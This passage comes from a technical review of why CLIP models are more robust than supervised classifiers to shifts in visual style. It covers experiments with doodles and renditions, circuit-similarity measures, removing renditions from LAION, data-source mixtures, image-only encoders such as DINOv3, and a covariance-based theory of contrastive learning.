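The seen-class bias probably contributes, but Kempf and colleagues could not repeat their test here because no second collection of doodles comparable to ImageNet-Sketch exists. The bias can't be the whole problem, because CLIP reached only 4.8% when its training data contained no doodles.

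Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions. Doodles look so unlike other images that the easiest solution for CLIP to learn might be to put them all in a separate region of the embedding space, close to captions that contain "doodle" or "quickdraw". That would work for half of the captions, but it would also keep a doodle of a penguin far from every other picture of a penguin. The researchers plotted the image vectors and found that the doodles did form a separate group.

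So they trained CLIP again with captions that never named the style, only "image" or "picture". The doodles now mixed with the other images in the embedding space, as hoped, but the accuracies got slightly worse:

| Captions | Classes seen as doodles (%) | Classes not seen as doodles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half name the style | 50.7 | 1.7 |
| None name the style | 46.2 | 0.7 |

The captions did cause the separation, but removing it did not help. A network can place two images near each other in the embedding space even if it processes them differently. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP processes doodles with separate parts of the network. A network could, in effect, memorise where to embed each class of doodle it saw in training. If it had seen doodles of cats but not of penguins, it would then recognise only the cats. To recognise a doodle of a penguin without having seen one, the network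 needs to process it with some of the same parts that it uses for penguins in other styles.

### Measuring shared features

To look for shared processing, Kempf and colleagues measured three things inside CLIP's image network. They started with its final output, the image vector.

The entries of this vector are hard to interpret one by one, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the vector as a longer list of features and then reconstructs the original from that list. Nearly all the features are zero for any one image. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of many features at once. Ideally, each feature then stands for something recognisable, such as stripes or wings.

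For every class in every style, the researchers recorded the 20 most active features of each image and counted how often each feature appeared. They then measured how many of the most frequent features two styles shared for the same class. If the top five features are 3, 8, 12, 40 and 51 for sketches of penguins and 3, 12, 17, 29 and 60 for photographs of penguins, the overlap is two out of five, or 40%. They repeated this for the top 10, 15 and 20 features and averaged the results over the 15 test classes and all pairs of styles that included the test style.

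The autoencoders found poor features in the models based on ImageNet-Captions, so these measurements come from models based on Conceptual 12M. The table sets them beside the changes in accuracy for that dataset:

| Change from natural-only training to | Shared features, clipart (points) | Accuracy, clipart (points) | Shared features, sketch (points) | Accuracy, sketch (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
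| Domain held out, others added | +7.1 | +6.5 | +4.1 | +2.9 |
| Domain partly seen, others added | +6.9 | +9.1 | +3.4 | +3.4 |

More diverse training went with more shared features in all four cases, and accuracy and shared features both rose more for clipart than for sketches. But the two gains match only loosely, since for each style the setup with the larger gain in accuracy had the smaller gain in shared features. Two styles are also too few to establish a trend, and Conceptual 12M already included images that weren't photographs.

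### Following a doodle through the network

The experiment with generic captions had shown that similar final vectors are not enough, so Kempf and colleagues also examined the layers before the output in the CLIP model from that experiment. This model's final vectors for doodles were mixed in with the others.

They first used centred kernel alignment, a standard way of comparing two sets of vectors. For each style, they averaged the vectors of each class and made a table of how similar every class was to every other. They then measured how closely the tables for two styles matched. If penguins are close to ducks and far from pizzas in both photographs and clipart, the tables match closely, even if the vectors for the two styles are in different parts of the space. The table for doodles matched those for the other styles least, and the difference was greater for the 15 classes that CLIP had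 not seen as doodles.

Similar vectors can still come from different computations, so the researchers also compared circuits. A circuit is the set of neurons, and the connections between them, that produces a particular answer. To find each circuit, they estimated how much setting each neuron to zero would change the score for the correct class. They kept the most important 10% of neurons in each layer, along with the three earlier neurons that most affected each of them. This gave one small circuit for every class in every style.

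The simplest comparison is the proportion of neurons that two diagrams share. If each has 100 neurons in a layer and 40 are in both, they contain 160 different neurons between them, so the overlap is 25%. Doodles shared the fewest neurons with the other styles. To take the connections into account as well, Kempf and colleagues used a method called the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel. Each neuron starts with a label for its position in the network. In each of three rounds it gets a new label that combines its own with those of its neighbours, so two circuits have a label in common only where both the neuron and its surroundings match. The number of common labels, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, gives the similarity:

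| Average similarity to the other styles | Quickdraw | Infograph | Painting | Real | Sketch | Clipart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 classes seen as doodles | 0.218 | 0.246 | 0.265 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.281 |
| 15 classes not seen as doodles | 0.211 | 0.258 | 0.274 | 0.272 | 0.275 | 0.278 |

The row for the 330 classes is the more persuasive evidence that CLIP learned doodles separately. CLIP recognised nearly half of those doodles, but its doodle circuits were the least similar to those for other styles. The row for the 15 classes is harder to interpret because CLIP had trained on those classes in every style except doodles, which alone could make the doodle circuits different.

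This evidence is correlational. Kempf and colleagues write that sufficient sharing is "crucial" for generalisation, but they did not force a network to share more of its circuits and check whether accuracy rose. A few thin lines on a white background have no colour or texture, so a network would presumably use some different neurons for them even if it generalised perfectly. The difference between 0.218 and 0.246 is also small compared with the drop in accuracy it is supposed to explain.

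They made these internal measurements only on CLIP. The results may help explain when diversity improves CLIP and when it doesn't, but they cannot explain why CLIP outperforms the classifier, because the classifier might share as many features and circuits between styles, or more. Running the same analysis on the classifiers they had already trained would have been a natural next step.

### Do other kinds of network learn the same structure?

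There is good evidence that networks trained on labels also need varied training data to recognise new combinations of familiar properties. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained ResNet-50 classifiers on simple, mostly artificial images to name two properties at once, such as shape and colour, and controlled which combinations appeared in training. When each property had three values and training paired each value with two of the other property's three, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations and often poor on new ones. Accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by about 78% when the digits appeared in new colours.

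More images of the same combinations didn't solve the problem. When each value was paired with only one other, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80% with four times as much data. Adding more values and more combinations helped. When the training data covered less than a tenth of the possible combinations, the networks relied on spurious features. When it covered between a quarter and three quarters, their accuracy on new combinations was 60 to 80%, and when it covered more than three quarters, their accuracy usually exceeded 90%.

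As the variety increased, the networks' internal vectors also became closer to additive, meaning that the vector for a red square was roughly a vector for "red" plus a vector for "square". It is easy to see why this would help. If styles and classes behaved in the same way, then

$$u_{\text{dog sketch}} = u_{\text{dog photo}} + \left(u_{\text{cat sketch}} - u_{\text{cat photo}}\right).$$

The part in brackets turns a photograph into a sketch. A network with this structure can learn that part from cats and apply it to dogs. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the vectors are exactly additive and otherwise independent of each other, two combinations for each value are enough to classify every other combination perfectly.

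CLIP had far more than two in the quickdraw experiment, where it saw doodles of 330 classes and saw each test class in five other styles. It still failed, so either its vectors for doodles were not additive in this sense, or the text vectors it used as a classifier could not use that additivity.

Uselis and colleagues also tested existing models, comparing OpenAI's CLIP with an ImageNet classifier and two versions of DINO, a method that learns from images without labels or captions. All did better on new combinations than a network trained from scratch, but none was close to perfect. CLIP was best at tasks involving colour, and DINOv2 at those involving shape, size and orientation. The large CLIP and DINO models were strongest overall, but they were also bigger than the ImageNet classifier and had trained on far more data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of captions. It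 does suggest that a network can learn this partly additive structure without text.

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) reports a similar result. It compares CLIP, DINO, DINOv2, an ImageNet classifier and other vision transformers after further training on shapes that each came in only two colours. Models that kept shape and colour in more separate parts of their vectors, a property called disentanglement, were better at new pairings of shape and colour.

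Abbasi, Rohban and Baghshah (2024), whom Kempf and colleagues cite, make a stronger claim for CLIP, that its loss encourages disentanglement. They tested a range of CLIP models on ImageNet-AO, a set of images that pair objects with unfamiliar attributes, and found that models with more disentangled image and text vectors were more accurate. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) objects that their method assumes a phrase's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, which need not be true. Their result is also only a correlation among CLIP models. If disentanglement helps DINO and ImageNet classifiers too, it would explain CLIP's lead only if CLIP has more of it than they do when trained on the same images, and none of these studies tests that.

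When CLIP is trained on web-scale data, its ability to handle new combinations seems to depend heavily on how often the parts appear in that data. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* finds that CLIP's performance on images of objects that never occurred together in training can be predicted from how often each object occurred. This suggests that CLIP may recognize a sketch of a penguin even if it was trained on none, since sketches and penguins are both common online. But in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues found that the accuracy of CLIP-based methods on artificial images fell steadily as more of the tested pairings were absent from training.

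### More concepts, but not more robustness

Captions could also help by teaching a network more concepts. *Interpreting CLIP* tests whether networks that encode more concepts are more robust, using 63,305 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, materials, colours and textures. A network counts as encoding a concept if some direction in its final vectors almost perfectly separates images with the concept from images without it.

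Robust zero-shot CLIP models encoded many more concepts than supervised ImageNet classifiers. For each of OpenAI's networks, between 77 and 105 concepts appeared in the zero-shot model but in neither a supervised classifier of the same design nor a version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. However, encoding many concepts is evidently not enough for effective robustness, because the CLIP models that Fang and colleagues trained on ImageNet-Captions have none, yet some of them encode about as many concepts as the robust models.

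The number of concepts a model encoded depended on its training text. Models trained on the photographs' titles, or on titles and descriptions, encoded many, but the model that also had the Flickr tags encoded barely more than a supervised ResNet-50. Kempf and colleagues used titles, descriptions and tags for their own ImageNet photographs, so their CLIP models may not have had many more concepts than their classifiers. If so, something else must explain CLIP's lead in their experiment. However, their template captions for the other styles could have changed the number of concepts, which nobody has measured in their models.

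A different property did separate the robust models from the rest. In many of them, a few entries of the image vector were far larger than the others. *Interpreting CLIP* detects this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the entries after rescaling them to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Entries that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3, while a vector of 99 zeros and a single 1 has a kurtosis of 98. In every network design tested, many robust CLIP models scored well above 3. The supervised classifiers and the ImageNet-Captions models stayed near 3. Further training the robust CLIP models on ImageNet lowered both their kurtosis and their robustness.

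Very large entries probably don't make a model robust. *Interpreting CLIP* suggests that both they and robustness result from training on data much larger and more varied than ImageNet. That would fit the general pattern, but all the supervised classifiers in the comparison were trained on ImageNet alone. Without a supervised classifier trained on equally large and varied data, it is impossible to tell whether the captions play any part.

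## Removing or mixing visual domains in web-scale data

Kempf and colleagues made CLIP better at unfamiliar styles by adding drawings and paintings to a training set of several hundred thousand photographs. Web-scale datasets already contain many such images, so researchers have to remove them to measure their effect at that scale.

One research group ran two experiments that removed images from LAION before training CLIP. Removing 8 million images that closely resembled those in ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test by only 5 points. Training only on clearly photographic images cut accuracy on drawings and paintings by almost half. The drop was smaller in the first experiment because millions of other drawings remained in the training data.

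### Removing near-copies of the test images

CLIP might do well on ImageNet-Sketch simply because LAION contains the test images or pictures almost identical to them. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They measured similarity by the dot product of two images' vectors in an existing CLIP model. CLIP recognised about 35% of the test sketches whose closest LAION image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

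That correlation could have another cause, since a typical-looking sketch is probably easy to recognise and also has many lookalikes. So they removed the lookalikes and retrained CLIP. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was even more similar. For example, if a test sketch of a penguin had a similarity of 0.6 to its closest ImageNet image, they would delete a LAION sketch with a similarity of 0.7 to the test sketch and keep one with 0.5. They also added ImageNet's training images, with template captions, to every version of LAION. After the deletions, CLIP's training data was no closer to the test images than ImageNet is.

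| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION (201 million images, with ImageNet added) | None | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Without lookalikes of ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Without lookalikes of ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Without lookalikes of any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

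A classifier trained on ImageNet with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet would get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The CLIP model in the second row got 44.8%, so it still had about 31 points of effective robustness. Near-copies of the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's accuracy on sketches.

The method kept any drawing that was not especially close to a test image. Sketches of other animals stayed in the training data, and a sketch of a penguin in an unusual pose could stay too. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023 and said that removing a whole style would require a very accurate way of recognising it, which they built for their next study.

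### Sorting LAION by style

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based mainly on texture. Natural images keep fine textures, such as those of fur or wood, and include photographs and very realistic computer graphics. Renditions, such as cartoons and sketches, have flat or simplified textures. Collages, photographs with large drawn elements and pictures of text are ambiguous. Two more people relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote matched the original label for 93% of them.

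The researchers then trained networks on 13,000 of the labelled images to sort the rest of LAION. They set strict thresholds so that 98% of the validation images accepted as natural were natural, and 98% of those accepted as renditions were renditions. As a result, the networks missed more than half of the images of each kind. From about 200 million LAION images, the researchers obtained LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They assigned neither label to the remaining 64%.

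Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that many standard test sets mix styles. Of 1,000 images from DomainNet's "real" domain, 111 were renditions. They therefore made cleaned versions of the test sets by applying the same strict sorting. Kempf and colleagues trained their natural-only models on images from this "real" domain, so the training data probably included some drawings, which would make the benefit of adding more look smaller.

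### CLIP without drawings

The main experiment compares CLIP models trained on different sets of 57 million images. In the table below, the photograph columns are averages over five test sets, including ImageNet, and the rendition columns are averages over seven: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet's five stylised domains.

| Training images | Photographs, standard tests (%) | Renditions, standard tests (%) | Photographs, cleaned tests (%) | Renditions, cleaned tests (%) |
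|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION images | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled CLIP's accuracy on the cleaned renditions and lowered its accuracy on the cleaned photographs by less than a percentage point. This comparison is more informative than the one with random LAION images, which also include many ambiguous pictures.

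The gap did not shrink with more data. With training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, CLIP trained on natural images was about 40% as accurate as CLIP trained on random LAION images on most of the cleaned rendition tests. Their accuracy on photographs was about equal.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also plotted effective robustness relative to ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, CLIP models had about the same effective robustness whether or not their training data contained renditions. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the models trained on LAION-Natural were well below the other CLIP models and much closer to the ImageNet trend. Removing renditions also lowered CLIP's effective robustness on DomainNet's stylised domains, but the comparison with ImageNet classifiers is unreliable there because the classifiers had fewer classes to tell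 apart.

Much of web-trained CLIP's lead on drawings and paintings therefore depends on training on such images. Its lead on unusual photographs comes from something else, which may partly be the use of ImageNet as the only reference test. CLIP can still apply some of what it learns from photographs to drawings, since 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes.

Two factors complicate the comparison. First, the researchers did not control which objects appear in each set, so LAION-Rendition may show the tested classes more or less often than LAION-Natural does. Second, replacing images also replaces their captions. A CLIP model that has seen few drawings has probably seen few captions with words such as "sketch" or "cartoon", so it may not respond well to test prompts that contain them.

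The experiment also does not show how well CLIP would recognise sketches after training on paintings and clipart but no sketches. It adds or removes all the styles together, so its gains combine the effects of training on the tested style and on the others. Kempf and colleagues separate these effects in smaller experiments.

### Why removing near-copies cost so little

According to the sorting networks, at least 11 million clear renditions remained in the most heavily pruned training set from 2023, compared with about 16 million before pruning. In the experiment with 57 million images, 13 million renditions were enough to double CLIP's accuracy, and random LAION images did almost as well with an estimated 5 to 8 million renditions. The pruned set therefore still had plenty of renditions to learn from, although they made up a smaller share of a much larger set.

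The pruned data also probably did not cause the seen-class bias that limited CLIP in the smaller experiments, because the method removed only the closest matches and likely left some drawings of most classes.

### How many renditions to include

Mayilvahanan and colleagues next varied the proportion of renditions while keeping the training set size fixed, to find the mixture with the best combined accuracy on photographs and renditions. They report the best ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1 in the text, but between 1:1 and 3:1 in a figure caption. Both ranges include an equal mixture. Either way, the best proportion is higher than LAION's 8 to 14%, and it was similar for training sets of different sizes.

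They also added renditions to fixed sets of natural images. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests, so CLIP learns features from photographs that are useful for drawings. But a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of extra photographs. Renditions improved accuracy on photographs only slightly, and the benefit soon levelled off.

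### Why more sources can lower robustness

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether a training set should draw on as many sources as possible. They trained CLIP on 5 to 15 million captioned images from each of six datasets: one from Flickr (YFCC), two from the general web (LAION and Conceptual 12M), and one each from Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo company Shutterstock.

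The best source varied by test. Images from Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and those from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, LAION, Conceptual 12M and Shutterstock were much better than the other three. On ImageNetV2, the test closest to ImageNet, all six sources produced the same trend.

Mixing YFCC and LAION images gave CLIP models intermediate robustness rather than combining the strengths of both sources. The trend line for models trained on 7.5 million images from each source fell between the lines for models trained on 15 million images from either source alone. Training on all 30 million images gave nearly the same line as the smaller mixture. As the share of LAION images rose, the line moved smoothly from the YFCC line to the LAION line. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, models trained on the mixture were more robust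 than those trained on YFCC alone but less robust than those trained on LAION alone.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model, a relative of the one that Miller and colleagues used to explain accuracy on the line. There are two classes, and each dataset has a direction that separates them. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the directions of two training sources, which contribute $n_1$ and $n_2$ images. A simple linear classifier trained on the mixture has, on average, the direction

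$$\bar\theta = \frac{n_1\theta_1 + n_2\theta_2}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

Let $t_{\text{id}}$ and $t_{\text{ood}}$ be the directions of the in-distribution and shifted tests. On the probit scale, the classifier's accuracies lie on a line with slope

$$k \cdot \frac{t_{\text{ood}} \cdot \bar\theta}{t_{\text{id}} \cdot \bar\theta},$$

where $k$ depends only on the two tests. A steeper slope means that the classifier keeps more of its accuracy under the shift.

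Suppose $k = 1$ and both sources have a dot product of 1 with the in-distribution test. With the shifted test, one source has a dot product of 0.5 and the other has 0.9, so their slopes are 0.5 and 0.9. For an equal mixture, the dot products average to 1 and 0.7, which gives a slope of 0.7. Changing the proportions can only move the slope between 0.5 and 0.9. Adding more data in the same proportions does not change it.

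Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained supervised classifiers on mixtures of two datasets of small images, so it is not unique to CLIP. Their CLIP experiments used at most 30 million images, but the trend lines changed little with the amount of data.

This fits the finding that new styles help. Photographs are a poor source for learning to recognise sketches, so adding clipart and paintings should raise robustness on sketches. But if the training set already consists of the most useful images for a test, adding any others makes it less suited to that test. Kempf and colleagues also found that CLIP became worse at sketches when other styles were added to photographs and sketches of every class. Adding another website to the training data may add no new style, and whether it helps depends on the test and on which images it replaces.

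A mixture with twice as many images can be more accurate on both tests even if its trend line is lower. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately on several kinds of shift, then taking more images from the sources that do better.

### The missing classifier

None of the LAION experiments includes a supervised classifier trained on the same images, so they cannot show whether CLIP depends on drawings more or less than a classifier would. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect other methods to behave the same way, citing Fang and colleagues, who did not vary the share of drawings. When Kempf and colleagues varied the styles, classifiers gained more raw accuracy than CLIP.

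In the closest supervised version of this experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers on about a million ImageNet images that their sorting network classified as natural, and others on random ImageNet samples of the same size. The two groups performed about equally well on every test. This result is little evidence about the value of training on drawings, since ImageNet had almost none to remove.

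Training supervised classifiers on LAION-Natural with and without LAION-Rendition would show how much they gain from drawings compared with CLIP, and there are feasible ways to label the images. Text matching, which found a class name in about 20% of LAION captions, might label some 11 million images in LAION-Natural. The method of Mehta and colleagues, which treats the nouns in captions as classes, could use many more. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) compares CLIP with supervised learning on web images and finds that CLIP makes better use of them, but it studies robustness to uneven class frequencies.

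### Web-scale encoders trained without captions

Image-only training is a partial substitute because it removes the captions without adding labels. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and Web-DINO, a version of the image-only method DINOv2, on the same 2 billion web images. At 5 billion parameters and above, Web-DINO overtook CLIP in average score on 16 benchmarks in which a language model answers questions about images. They also tested Web-DINO on ImageNet, segmentation and depth estimation, but not on the shifted versions of ImageNet.

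*DINOv3* (2025) fills in half of this comparison. It introduces a larger image-only encoder and tests it alongside Web-DINO and several encoders trained with captions. In each case the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained a simple classifier on its features, using ImageNet's labelled images:

| Encoder | Trained on | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
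|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | Images and captions | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and captions | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | Images and captions | 87.9 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 81.6 | 71.9 |
| AIMv2 | Images and captions | 87.9 | 82.3 | 67.1 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 |
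| Web-DINO | Images only | 85.9 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 |
| Franca | Images only | 84.8 | 67.6 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 54.5 |

DINOv3 comes within about a point of the best caption-trained encoders on both rendition tests, with slightly lower accuracy on ImageNet, so an encoder can learn features this robust without captions. The image-only encoders also differ greatly in robustness. DINOv3 is only 1.1 points better than DINOv2 on ImageNet but 10 points better on ImageNet-R, and captions cannot explain that difference because neither model trained on them.

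The encoders in the table differ in size, training data and much else, so the table does not show that captions are useless. DINOv3 learned from a selection of Instagram images, and a tenth of its training batches came from ImageNet. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder each processed more than 40 billion image-text pairs. Web-DINO could be compared more fairly with the CLIP models that Fan and colleagues trained on the same images, but the table omits those models. Testing them in the same way would allow this comparison without further training of the encoders.

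These scores also don't measure zero-shot accuracy, since every classifier learned from ImageNet's labels. Keeping the encoders fixed matters because *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that after fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP gets worse on the datasets least like ImageNet.

For supervised training at a similar scale, *DINOv3* cites older results from ViT-22B, a 22-billion-parameter network trained on 3 to 4 billion labelled images from JFT, a private Google collection. ViT-22B scored 94.3% on ImageNet-R, above every encoder in the table, but its 83.8% on ImageNet-A and 74.3% on ObjectNet are below Perception Encoder's scores. The testing procedure was slightly different, so small gaps mean little. Still, a network trained on billions of labelled images can evidently do very well on renditions.

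A smaller experiment in *DINOv3* tests the choice of images more directly by training the same image-only method on data selected in different ways from one pool. Compared with using the raw pool, choosing images that resembled existing benchmark datasets raised ImageNet accuracy from 84.8% to 86.7%, but accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows oddly placed objects, only from 70.3% to 70.7%. Choosing images to cover visual concepts more evenly raised ImageNet accuracy less, to 85.4%, but ObjectNet accuracy more, to 72.3%. This broader coverage is diversity of content, though, not necessarily of visual domain, and the experiment did not include a test on drawings.

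High scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are no longer evidence that a model can handle an unfamiliar style, since web-scale training data contains so many renditions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *LAION-C* to older tests that distort images with effects such as blur. They designed six new distortions to be unfamiliar even to models trained on LAION. These were much harder for current models, yet the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers.

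## Why rich captions could make contrastive training more robust

Kempf and colleagues suggested that rich captions might explain CLIP's lead in effective robustness, relying partly on a mathematical argument by Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*. The paper analyses a simplified version of CLIP and proves that, under certain conditions, training on detailed captions makes a model rely less on spurious features than training on labels does, and that this advantage shrinks as the captions become less detailed. Fang and colleagues, however, had concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training images.

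The proofs rest on strong assumptions, and part of the advantage turns out to come from the simplified loss instead of the captions.

### Similarity as a covariance

Xue and colleagues assume that an image and its caption come from the same list of features, written as a vector $z$. For a picture of a cow in a field, one entry might measure how much the animal looks like a cow, and another how much the ground looks like grass. One matrix turns the list into an image, another turns it into a caption, and both results contain random noise. The caption may leave out some features.

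CLIP's two deep networks become two matrices, $W_I$ for images and $W_T$ for text, so the encoders are linear. The loss is simpler too. It comes from *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (2023) and replaces the softmax with plain differences between scores. With $n$ image-caption pairs and $s_{ij}$ as the score of image $i$ with caption $j$, it is

$$L = \frac{1}{2n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \left[ (s_{ij} - s_{ii}) + (s_{ji} - s_{ii}) \right] + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert W_I^\top W_T \rVert_F^2.$$

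A model lowers this loss by raising the scores of correct pairs and lowering those of incorrect pairs. The last term, with $\lambda > 0$, stops the weights from growing without limit.

This loss has an exact solution. The scores depend on the encoders only through the product $G = W_I^\top W_T$, and the loss is equal to

$$L = -\langle G, S \rangle + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert G \rVert_F^2,$$

where $S$ is the covariance between images and captions in the training data, and $\langle G, S \rangle$ means multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. The minimum is at $G = S/\lambda$, provided that the embedding space has enough dimensions. Training the model therefore amounts to computing a covariance matrix.

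In terms of features, the score of an image with features $z$ and a text with features $z'$ is, apart from a constant and a small error,

$$s \approx \sum_{i} \sum_{j} C_{ij}\, z_i\, z'_j.$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the covariance between image feature $i$ and caption feature $j$ in the training data. If pictures with grass tend to have captions about cows, grass gets a positive weight in the score for the word "cow", so grass in any image raises that score. Whether this causes mistakes depends on how much weight the cow itself gets.

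### Contrast within a class

The first of the paper's two settings has two classes, say cows ($y = 1$) and camels ($y = -1$). The core feature, the animal's appearance, follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The spurious feature, the background, has mean $a$, which is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. In the training data, $a$ equals $y$ with a probability $p$ close to 1. In the test data, the background is independent of the animal, so half of the images break the correlation.

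Cows differ in colour, shape and pose, whereas patches of grass look much alike. During training, the grassy background is therefore a more reliable clue than the animal.

For the classifier, Xue and colleagues use a theorem from *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), which applies to models with many more parameters than training examples. Such a model can separate nearly all the training images by their backgrounds and memorise the few exceptions. It correctly classifies at most a third of the test images that break the correlation, which is worse than guessing. Even if it gets every other test image right, its overall accuracy is at most 2/3.

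For the contrastive model, the covariance matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 + \sigma^2 & 2p - 1 \\ 2p - 1 & 1 + \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{spu}}$ is the standard deviation of the background feature. The text prompt for "cow" has a 1 for the animal and a 0 for the background, since cows appear equally often on both backgrounds in the test distribution. An image's score with this prompt is

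$$(1 + \sigma^2)\, z_{\text{core}} + (2p - 1)\, z_{\text{spu}}.$$

The prompt for "camel" gets the same score with the opposite sign, so the model answers "cow" when this number is positive.

The $\sigma^2$ comes from what Xue and colleagues call intra-class contrasting. The loss rewards the model for matching a picture of a brown cow lying down with its own caption and not with the caption of a black cow standing up. Grass looks much the same in both pictures, so it helps little with this and the model gives more weight to the animal. A classifier's loss doesn't reward telling the two pictures apart, since both have the label "cow".

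Take $\sigma = 1$, with $p$ almost 1 and a background that hardly varies. The score is then $2 z_{\text{core}} + z_{\text{spu}}$. For a cow on sand, $z_{\text{spu}} = -1$ and $z_{\text{core}} = 1 + \zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a standard normal variable. The score is $1 + 2\zeta$, which is positive 69% of the time. For a cow on grass it is $3 + 2\zeta$, which is positive 93% of the time. The average accuracy across the two backgrounds is 81%. A model that ignored the background would reach only 84%, because some cows look like camels. Xue and colleagues state that no model can exceed 85%.

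On test images from the training distribution, the classifier is more accurate, at 99.4% against about 93% for the contrastive model. The contrastive model is still more accurate under the shift, so it also has higher effective robustness. When Kempf and colleagues held out a whole domain, CLIP usually had higher effective robustness but not higher raw accuracy.

### Sharing features between classes

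The paper's other setting concerns objects that appear in pictures labelled as something else. Suppose nearly all pictures labelled "tree" show green leaves, while some pictures of wolves or ski resorts have bare trees in the background. A classifier learns from the wolf picture only that it shows a wolf, so it still associates trees with green. If the wolf picture's caption mentions the tree, CLIP can learn that trees need not be green.

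To formalise this, Xue and colleagues divide $2m$ classes into $m$ pairs. Each pair has one core feature and one spurious feature. In an image from a given pair:

- The pair's core feature is +1 for one of the two classes and −1 for the other.
- The pair's spurious feature has size $\alpha$, which is larger than 1. In training its sign always agrees with that of the core feature, but in the test its sign is random.
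- The core and spurious features of all the other pairs also appear, as background details. Their signs are random and their sizes are $\beta$ and $\alpha\beta$, with $\beta$ below 1.

Each pair supplies $1/m$ of the images. The covariance between a pair's core feature in the images and the same feature in the captions is

$$\frac{1 + (m-1)\beta^2}{m},$$

while the covariance between its spurious feature in the images and its core feature in the captions is only $\alpha/m$. When trees appear in the background of other pictures, they raise the covariance between trees and the word "tree". They add nothing to the covariance between green and "tree", because in those pictures the two are unrelated. The more often trees appear elsewhere, the less green matters.

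Write $A = 1 + (m-1)\beta^2$. If the spurious feature of a test image has the wrong sign, its score with the correct prompt is $A - \alpha^2$ (after multiplying all scores by $m$). Its highest possible score with a class from another pair is $\beta(A + \alpha^2)$. The model classifies every image correctly if

$$A - \alpha^2 > \beta\,(A + \alpha^2).$$

With $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1/3$, this requires $A$ to exceed 200, so $m$ must exceed 1,792, which is 3,584 classes. Here are two cases:

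| | $m$ = 1,000 | $m$ = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 112 | 334 |
| Score with the correct prompt, misleading image | 12 | 234 |
| Highest possible score with another pair's prompt | 71 | 145 |
| Accuracy on all test images | About 50% | 100% |

The accuracy is 50% in the first case because the model still correctly classifies the half of the images whose spurious feature has its usual sign.

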